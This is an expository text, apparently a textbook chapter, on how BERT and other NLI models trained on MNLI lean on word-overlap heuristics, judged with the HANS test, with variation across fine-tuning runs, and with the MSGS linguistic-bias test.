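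The words in HANS had to be chosen carefully, because a model could reject an absurd hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, ran into this problem when they turned SNLI hypotheses into the passive and swapped subject and object, which produced sentences like "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". After training on data that included such sentences, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 96% of them correctly, against 68% of the original hypotheses. When they instead swapped people's names in another dataset, the classifier got only 16% of the swapped sentences right. HANS mostly uses nouns for people, such as "judge" and "tourist", and verbs that can plausibly take any of these nouns as subject or object.

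As a second control, the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the patterns that a template requires. For example, to see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader has to know that a clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to expect this of a model whose training data contained "believed" only before a noun.

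HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. Given "The actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that he did not, which points to contradiction. Models trained on MNLI still choose among three labels, so the researchers counted either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Adding those two labels' probabilities together, or merging the labels before training, did not make much difference.

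### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise to words in the hypothesis and ignores their order. ESIM processes each sentence with an LSTM in both directions. SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence and combines the words phrase by phrase. Only BERT was pretrained. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the HANS results split by the correct answer.

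| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models nearly always answered "entailment". Averaged over the whole test, DA scores about 50% and BERT about 55%. As in the agreement tests, the separate columns are needed to distinguish guessing from always giving the same answer, because both average about 50% but only a coin toss would score about 50% in all six columns. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) points out that a model picking at random among three labels leans towards non-entailment, because two of the three count as that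 answer. It would be right on a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the others, which also averages to 50%.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, built a model specifically to exploit word overlap. It identified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, and DA and ESIM identified almost none.

BERT's few successes come mostly from certain constructions. The next table shows the percentage accuracy on the 15 templates where the heuristics fail.

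| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 3 | 0 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 1 | 25 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 6 | 18 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 1 | 39 |
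| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 0 |
| **Subsequence** | | | |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 9 | 2 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 0 | 6 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 5 | 1 |
| The senators paid in the office danced | The senators paid in the office | 3 | 0 |
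| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived | The actors presented the doctors | 11 | 10 |
| **Constituent** | | | |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 29 | 49 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 2 | 0 |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 1 | 22 |
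| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 20 | 1 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 0 | 8 |

Some of BERT's 39% on conjunctions probably comes from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when a pair contains a conjunction. On entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", BERT scored 77%, its only score below 98% on an entailment template. It therefore answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the conjunction pairs where that is right and for 23% of those where it is wrong.

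The two conditional cases show that BERT partly grasps words like "if" and "unless". Neither clause of "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" has to be true. BERT rejected the clause after the conditional word ("the doctor resigned") about half the time and never rejected the other clause ("the lawyer danced"). It always accepted the clause after words like "because", where that clause is entailed. BERT's results also vary between fine-tuning runs. Min and colleagues report 28% accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs over 100 runs, compared with 16% here.

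### From the answers to the heuristic

McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the heuristics, not that the models use them. A general tendency to answer "entailment" could also explain the behaviour, but a model with that tendency would score only about 35% on MNLI. Something about the HANS pairs must therefore lead the models to answer "entailment". It may not be word overlap, because the HANS sentences are also short and use a small vocabulary, and HANS has no low-overlap pairs for comparison.

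Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, made that comparison with human-written sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on all of SNLI, sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
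| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 20% to 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0% to 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The top row closely resembles the HANS result, so templates and short sentences cannot be the whole cause. (Some of the 13.3% may reflect wrong labels, which Rajaee and colleagues say are more common among such unusual pairs.) But a single new word in the hypothesis is often enough to restore good performance. RoBERTa shows the same jump, from 17.6% to 92.7%. The rule BERT follows therefore seems narrower than "more overlap means entailment". BERT may detect a word in the hypothesis that clashes with the premise, such as "women" where the premise has "men", and predict "entailment" when the hypothesis has no new words.

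BERT gets only 55.5% of entailed pairs right when few words overlap. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, and HANS cannot detect it.

It is also hard to tell which of the three heuristics a model uses. DA has no information about word order, so it can't distinguish the other two from lexical overlap. BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence sentences may be harder, or that a model can learn the broader rule with exceptions. The MNLI counts would fit the second suggestion, since 58 training pairs contradict the constituent heuristic and only 14 more contradict the subsequence heuristic.

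### People on the same test

If people also failed on HANS, the results would be weak evidence that the models use shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues recruited 200 crowdworkers, who each judged 57 HANS pairs and ten control pairs. In five controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise. The researchers excluded everyone who got a control pair wrong, which left 95 people. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with the project also judged 114 HANS pairs each.

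The linguists averaged 97% on HANS and the crowdworkers 76%. Crowdworkers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the HANS crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas BERT averaged about 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed ones.

Discarding 105 of 200 people would not guarantee that balance. The controls would exclude anyone who always answered "entailment", but people who relied on word overlap could still pass, because the negated hypotheses contain "did not", which is missing from the premise.

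Even if people's results are balanced on average, they can still make the same kind of error as the models on particular constructions. Psycholinguists have found that some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later answer "yes" when asked whether Jerry played the violin. The subsequence templates in HANS include sentences of this type.

### Training data or architecture

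DA's architecture ignores word order, so no training set could teach it to distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". The other three models can represent word order, and the dispute is about why they do not use it.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Their main argument concerns BERT. Goldberg had found it good at subject-verb agreement, so it must have some way to tell the subject from other nouns, yet it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. They doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI erased this knowledge, since MNLI is small compared with BERT's pretraining text. They think it more likely that BERT never learned from MNLI that the knowledge matters for inference. The argument has a gap, because finding the noun that a verb agrees with is not the same as working out who did what to whom.

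Min and colleagues framed the disagreement as two hypotheses. If BERT has the syntactic information but has not learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. If BERT lacks the information, it will need many examples of every construction. When they added about 400 pairs with swapped subjects and objects to MNLI, accuracy also rose on sentences with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which supports the first hypothesis. Passive sentences remained difficult, so the second may hold for them.

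SPINN's results suggest that architecture affects how much a model relies on the heuristics. SPINN had the same training data as DA and ESIM but did somewhat better on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, so a suitable model must be able to find some evidence against the heuristics in MNLI. The gain is small, though, and SPINN was given the parse trees instead of having to infer them.

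Tu and colleagues compared models with different pretraining, fine-tuning them all on MNLI for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, both labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Models trained on the same MNLI pairs thus get very different HANS scores, so a shortage of evidence in MNLI does not fully explain the failures. But the improvement depends on the few counterexamples in MNLI. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap, most of the pretrained models fell to nearly 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Apparently, pretraining helps a model learn from rare counterexamples, but the model still needs them.

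Rajaee and colleagues tested whether pretraining creates the bias. They gave BERT the NLI task as a fill-in-the-blank question, without fine-tuning, and it scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. The bias therefore appears during fine-tuning. However, BERT could barely do the task before fine-tuning (42% on MNLI), so its lack of bias doesn't show that it started with a better rule.

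In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a model can't be blamed for failing a test of this general kind unless its training data contained enough information for the task. They formally define a dataset as fair if a simple learner that combines meanings step by step along a parse tree can learn the task perfectly from it. Training data meets this standard if it shows how each operator, such as "not" or "every", acts on every input it can receive. HANS does not guarantee this. Its verb control ensures that MNLI includes sentences in which a clause follows "believed", but not that MNLI shows what follows from such sentences.

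Geiger and colleagues then built artificial NLI datasets that are fair in this sense, but standard neural networks still failed to generalize as required. Only models designed for the task reached high accuracy, and even they made errors. A shortage of evidence is therefore a good explanation for much of the HANS results, but sufficient evidence would not guarantee that a standard network learns the intended rule.

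### Objections to HANS as a test

HANS includes sentences that people are unlikely to write, such as "The senators paid in the office danced". In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) report that training sentences often have 20 or 30 words or word pieces, of which one or two overlap, while HANS sentences are shorter and overlap almost completely. They suspect that this mismatch explains their own model's low scores, so a low score might partly reflect how unfamiliar the sentences are to the model.

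McCoy and colleagues defend templates by arguing that they allow control over plausibility and guarantee that a model with a given heuristic fails on a known part of the test. They also argue that a test has to depart from the training data to reveal what a model has learned. The results count against unfamiliarity as the main cause of the models' errors, because the models get nearly all the entailed pairs right, even though those pairs are just as short and use the same words. Models also failed on the pilot study's more familiar sentences, which McCoy and Linzen assembled from clauses and word combinations that occur in MNLI.

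Templates also make the test easy to learn. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on part of HANS, and all quickly reached 100% on the rest. The same models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, a paraphrase test made by swapping words in real sentences. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, treat such rapid learning as a sign that the model was already capable and the original training data was at fault. On a different word-overlap test, training on as few as 100 examples closed almost the entire performance gap. But a model can also learn the patterns of 30 templates without learning anything general about syntax. A high score after training on similar sentences is therefore weaker evidence than a low score without such training.

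Some labels are open to dispute too. HANS labels follow from the logic of the template, which is a stricter standard than MNLI's. By MNLI's standard, some readers may accept that "The artists saw the authors" follows from "Probably the artists saw the authors". Min and colleagues mention a similar problem with swapped sentences in their data, since "The buyer met the seller" makes it likely that the seller met the buyer. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) notes that much of the disagreement among annotators in language-understanding datasets is a matter of judgment, so even a careful person will sometimes be marked wrong. Crowdworkers scored 76%, so it may be unreasonable to expect a model trained on crowd labels to reach 100%. However, disputed labels cannot explain a score of 0% on "The artist mentioned the senators".

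Bowman mainly objects to how researchers cite such results. He counts HANS among the findings that rightly exposed brittle models, but warns against presenting the failures of older systems as limits of current ones. The four models in the 2019 study date from 2016 to 2018, and by 2020 RoBERTa-large had reached 77.1% on HANS with no change to the MNLI training data.

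## Fine-tuning BERT on inference data: variation between runs and the order of learning

The original HANS study reported one set of scores for BERT, measured after fine-tuning. A single set of final scores cannot show how much a model's reliance on the heuristics depends on chance, or whether the model learns the heuristics before the exceptions to them. Researchers have since fine-tuned BERT on MNLI many times and tested it at intervals during training.

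### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, each time with a small classifier on top that turns BERT's output into scores for the three labels. The runs differed only in the classifier's random initial weights and the random order of the training pairs. They all started from the same pretrained BERT weights and made three passes through the data.

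On MNLI the copies were very similar. Their accuracy on the development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, there were 6,526 that all 100 copies got right and 526 that they all got wrong. Some of the 526 have doubtful labels, but in others the premise and hypothesis share many words and the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. In one, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two names.

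On HANS the copies differed much more. The table gives accuracy in per cent over the 100 copies.

| Part of HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Entailment: subsequence | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Entailment: constituent | 96 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Non-entailment: overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Non-entailment: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
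| Non-entailment: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the variation is in the counterexamples to lexical overlap. The next table splits them by construction and adds the scores of the BERT model from the original HANS study.

| Premise → hypothesis (not entailed) | Original BERT | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 0 | 66 | 19 |
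| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 25 | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 18 | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 39 | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Chance error from the test sentences cannot explain a spread this large. Each construction has 1,000 pairs, so if the pairs were independent, this error would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The copies' scores on swapped subjects and objects have a standard deviation of 17 points.

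The original BERT scored below the mean on all five constructions. It scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but another copy scored 66%, so fine-tuning BERT on MNLI does not always produce this failure. The failure on passives is much more consistent, because no copy scored above 4%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that runs vary because the loss on MNLI has many local minima that BERT is equally likely to reach but that correspond to different rules. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the loss, so training tends to stop there. In their account, the initial classifier weights and the order of the examples determine, more or less arbitrarily, which minimum a run reaches. To reduce the variation, McCoy and colleagues propose either models with stronger built-in biases toward some rules or training data that covers more constructions. They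 did not examine the loss around the copies to check their explanation.

### Straight lines between the copies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did examine it, using the same 100 copies. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights. Two trained copies are then two low points, and we can walk from one to the other in a straight line by mixing their weights:

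mixed weights = α × weights of copy A + (1 − α) × weights of copy B,

where α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss does not rise along the way, the two copies are linearly connected, a property called linear mode connectivity. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights would always be connected.

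The researchers tested mixtures on 512 MNLI pairs, varying α in steps of 0.1. For each value of α, they compared the mixture's loss with the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds that average. They used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two copies, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the copies into two groups.

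| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88 | 12 |
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on lexical-overlap counterexamples | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the row above | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

The algorithm used only the losses on MNLI, but every copy in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on the lexical-overlap counterexamples. Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two clusters' means accounts for only about 30% of the variance among the 100 copies. Almost all the rest is within the larger cluster.

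Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as unaware of syntax and the larger one as aware of it. But copies in the larger cluster tend to do worse than those in the smaller one on counterexamples to the constituent heuristic, so being aware of syntax does not mean following the intended rule. The researchers infer that the copies in the larger cluster have learned a different heuristic that requires recognizing phrases. Another possible reason the smaller cluster does better is that all the constituent counterexamples contain a word such as "unless", "or" or "probably", which a model that ignores word order could learn to associate with non-entailment.

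The smaller cluster's MNLI accuracy is only half a point lower, but that is 2.5 of the larger cluster's standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for the gap on the counterexamples. The smaller cluster could therefore simply contain the less successful runs. Juneja and colleagues respond that copies that do better on the constituent counterexamples tend to do worse on MNLI. Differences in general quality alone would not produce that pattern.

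The barriers separate the clusters only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths from a copy in one cluster to a copy in the other along which the MNLI loss hardly changed. Between the two ends, these paths passed through models with a high loss on the lexical-overlap counterexamples. This supports the idea that models can reach a low MNLI loss with very different rules, and that many of these models rely on word overlap.

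The clusters may also be specific to BERT and the usual way of fine-tuning it. Copies of RoBERTa had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did much better on the lexical-overlap counterexamples. The clusters among BERT copies largely disappeared when the researchers first trained the classifier with BERT's weights frozen and then trained everything together. With BERT frozen, the classifier has no separate minima, so all runs begin the second stage with about the same weights.

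### Where in the network the copies differ

BERT processes a text in twelve layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the copies diverge. They selected the ten copies that scored best on the lexical-overlap counterexamples and the ten that scored worst. They then joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching, and tested the combined model on MNLI. If the two copies represent sentences the same way at the join, the combined model should perform as well as the originals.

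The combined model lost almost no accuracy when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When the join was later, combining a copy from the best ten with one from the worst ten reduced accuracy significantly, but combining two copies from the same group still barely reduced it. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies build similar, generally useful features in their early layers and differ in how they use those features in the last few layers.

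The early layers may agree only because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights. If fine-tuning changes those layers only slightly, any two copies will match there. The shared starting weights do not explain the divergence in the late layers, which appears between the two groups and not within them.

### What BERT learns first

The final scores don't show whether copies that handle some counterexamples began with the heuristic or avoided it from the start. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used an artificial heuristic, whose reliability they could control, to study the beginning of fine-tuning. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI pairs: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment or 2 for neutral. The number matched the correct label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these pairs, depending on the experiment. At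 90%, the number was right in 27% of the training set and wrong in 3%.

Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on test pairs with the right number and fell to almost 0% on pairs with the wrong one, because it was following the number and ignoring the sentences. The effect was strongest when the number was right 90% of the time, but BERT also relied on the number early in training when it was right only 60% of the time. By the end of ordinary fine-tuning, BERT gets about 84% of MNLI pairs right from the sentences alone. A model can therefore learn a rule first even if the rule is much less accurate than what the model could learn later.

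A number that encodes the label is an easier clue than word overlap, so this experiment alone does not show what happens with natural heuristics. Utama and colleagues also trained ten copies of BERT, each on only 2,000 ordinary MNLI pairs (about 0.5% of the training set), to represent an early stage of learning. To test these copies, they split the MNLI development set into pairs that a simple model could label from word overlap ("easy") and pairs that it could not ("hard"). They made a second such split using a simple model that saw only the hypothesis.

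| Clue used to divide the pairs | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The copies trained on little data did much better on examples where the clues work than on examples where they don't. As with the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI, this gap does not prove that the copies relied only on those clues. The result from Rajaee and colleagues is more direct evidence that BERT relies on word overlap, since fewer than a hundred training examples were enough to make it answer "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS.

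The losses during full MNLI training also fit this order. Utama and colleagues found that the easiest quarter of the examples in each batch reached a loss below 0.1 while the loss on most of the others was still high. They suggest that the heuristics may explain this fast drop, and they use the drop to pick examples for a training method that discourages them.

### Slower progress on counterexamples

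Tu and colleagues followed BERT over a much longer period, testing it after each of 20 passes through MNLI. Its accuracy on the MNLI development set levelled off around the third pass, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

They saw a similar delay inside MNLI when they tracked the non-entailed pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes to get close to zero. Accuracy on such pairs in the development set kept improving until around the tenth pass, whereas accuracy on all pairs had levelled off by about the fifth.

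Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and found that it correctly classified 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, but only 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. They point out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low HANS score does not reflect reliance on overlap alone. Another difference is that many of these MNLI pairs have a word in the hypothesis that is not in the premise, which Rajaee and colleagues found makes such pairs much easier for BERT.

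The gains on HANS after longer training were also uneven. The next table compares the average accuracy of the 100 copies, fine-tuned for three passes, with that of the BERT models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes. They kept the version with the best MNLI accuracy from each run. Accuracy is in per cent over both labels, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50.

| Heuristic tested | 100 copies, three passes | Tu and colleagues, up to 20 passes |
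|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 62 | 75.8 |
| Subsequence | 52 | 52.7 |
| Constituent | 56 | 59.1 |

A score of 75.8% means the models got at least 51.6% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right, even if they made no errors on the entailed half. They had learned almost nothing about the subsequence pairs. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different software. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, reached a HANS average of 62.9% after three passes, about the same as the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got from longer training. Curves from successive passes of the same models are therefore better evidence of the effect of longer training than comparisons between studies.

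Tu and colleagues' count of counterexamples in MNLI may explain the uneven gains. Of the 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, about 85% are of the lexical-overlap type, which leaves only about 110 pairs for the other two types together, out of almost 393,000 pairs in MNLI. More passes can help a model learn from the existing counterexamples but do not add new ones. Removing the counterexamples lowered HANS accuracy, which showed that the models depend on them.

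Longer training helped much less on another task in the same study. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases among pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested it on PAWS, the paraphrase test with swapped words. Earlier work had reported 33.5% accuracy on PAWS, and longer training raised it only to 36.1%. The Quora data contains 247 counterexamples, which are pairs with identical words that are not paraphrases. Tu and colleagues suggest that a model needs more of them for PAWS because its sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS.

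Some runs may also come to rely more on a heuristic as training continues. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the Quora data and compared their clusters at three points during training. In the cluster with the lower PAWS scores, copies that began near the edge sometimes drifted towards the other cluster, while those near the centre moved further in. These runs lasted only three passes through the data, so they do not show whether the copies would have left that cluster after ten or twenty.

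Longer training did not remove the variation between runs. Across the five runs by Tu and colleagues, accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over both labels. If nearly all of this comes from the non-entailed half, as it did among the 100 copies, the standard deviation on that half is close to 10 points, not much below the 12 points after three passes. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but they show no sign that all runs eventually learn the same rule.

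### Examples that models forget

If counterexamples are hard to learn, we should be able to find them by tracking which training examples a model keeps getting wrong. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested this idea. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at one point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. A model can forget an example because each weight update fits the model to the current batch and may undo what it learned from other examples.

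The researchers tracked the MNLI training pairs with BERT and two simpler models, one that ignores word order and one based on an LSTM. They measured word overlap in the forgettable pairs by dividing the number of words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined. They also counted the hypotheses that contain a word from a short list that includes "not", "no" and "never".

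| | Pairs | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Listed word, contradictions | Listed word, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 392,703 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Forgettable, bag of words | 63,390 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Forgettable, LSTM | 46,740 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Forgettable, BERT | 17,748 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Across MNLI, entailed pairs have more word overlap on average than other pairs, but they have less among the pairs that the two simpler models forget. The link between negation and contradiction also almost disappears or reverses among these forgettable pairs, so they contain an unusually large share of exceptions to both heuristics. BERT forgets fewer pairs, and word overlap does not distinguish the labels among them. But these are averages over thousands of pairs, and a pair can also be forgettable because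 its label is wrong.

To test whether the forgettable pairs contain useful evidence, the researchers took BERT models already fine-tuned on MNLI for three passes and fine-tuned them for three more on only the 63,390 pairs that the bag-of-words model had forgotten. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs, not the extra training. Fine-tuning on BERT's own forgettable pairs raised HANS accuracy to 68.9%.

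### How many runs, and which scores

The variation between runs affects any comparison of two models or training methods on HANS. Suppose that two methods are equally good and that the accuracy of each on lexical-overlap counterexamples has a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, as it did for the 100 copies. If researchers average over *n* runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

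12 × √(2/*n*) percentage points.

This comes to 17 points with one run each, 7.6 with five, 5.4 with ten and 1.7 with a hundred. A lead of ten points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. On MNLI, where all 100 copies were within 1.2 points of each other, a single run would have given a reasonable estimate.

Researchers usually decide when to stop training by keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a development set similar to the training data. Tu and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because accuracy on the counterexamples can still change a lot after accuracy on the MNLI development set has levelled off.

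Each construction needs a separate score, even when results are averaged over many runs. The best of the 100 copies got 55% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right, but no copy got more than 4% right on passives, one of the five constructions in that set. The best copy must therefore have averaged at least 68% on the other four.

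## Word position or syntax: the MSGS test of RoBERTa

MNLI contains a few hundred counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, so a model's HANS score depends partly on how well it learns from rare evidence. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed that evidence. They fine-tuned models on sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well, one about the string of words and one about grammar, and then tested which rule each model had learned. Since both rules fit the training data, learning either one reflects a preference rather than a mistake.

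### Nine features

The test, called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), uses nine features, each a yes-or-no question about a sentence. The first five in the table are surface features and the last four are linguistic.

| Feature | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased a mouse |
| Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse | The cat meowed |
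| Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? | That cat chased the mouse | That cat chased a mouse |
| Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased the mouse |
| Title case | Is it capitalized like a title? | The Cat Chased a Mouse | The cat chased a mouse |
| Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept | The cats meow |
| Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
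| Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |

In a control construction, one noun has a role in two parts of the sentence. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" is not a control construction, because "likely" describes the whole event rather than Sue.

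A model that classifies sentences by their first word follows the absolute-position heuristic, which decides by what stands at a fixed place in the string. (For agreement, the corresponding rule is to match the verb to the first noun.)

Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 tasks, and each task has 50,000 sentences.

### One task, sentence by sentence

The next table shows a task that pairs absolute position with syntactic position. Its sentences are invented and simpler than those in MSGS, which usually have two clauses and four words like "the" or "some".

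| Use | Sentence | First word "the"? | Main verb in "-ing"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats that chase this mouse are purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These cats that are chasing the mouse purr | no | no | 0 |
| Inoculation | These cats that chase the mouse are purring | no | yes | 1 |
| Inoculation | The cats that are chasing this mouse purr | yes | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that the boy left were alarming every judge | no | yes | 1 |
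| Test | The reports that this boy was leaving alarmed every judge | yes | no | 0 |

Every sentence contains "the" and a verb in "-ing", so a model cannot succeed just by finding either one. It has to use the position of "the" or work out which verb is the main verb. Both methods give the right label on the training sentences, but they always disagree on the test sentences, where only identifying the main verb gives the right label.

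With only two training sentences, other rules would fit too, such as "the sentence ends in '-ing'". To make such coincidences less likely, Warstadt and colleagues used several templates for most tasks, with different ones for training and testing. Here, the training sentences have a relative clause ("that chase this mouse") and the test sentences have a clause that gives the content of the reports. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they also used different words in the two sets, so a model could not pass by memorizing a list.

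A model might still do badly on the test because the new templates confuse it. The researchers checked for this with another set of sentences, built from the test templates, on which the two rules agree.

### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score, or LBS, is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers on the test sentences and the labels given by the linguistic rule. It uses four counts. *TP* is the number of sentences with label 1 that the model marks 1, and *FN* is the number that it marks 0. *TN* is the number of sentences with label 0 that it marks 0, and *FP* is the number that it marks 1. Then

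LBS = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

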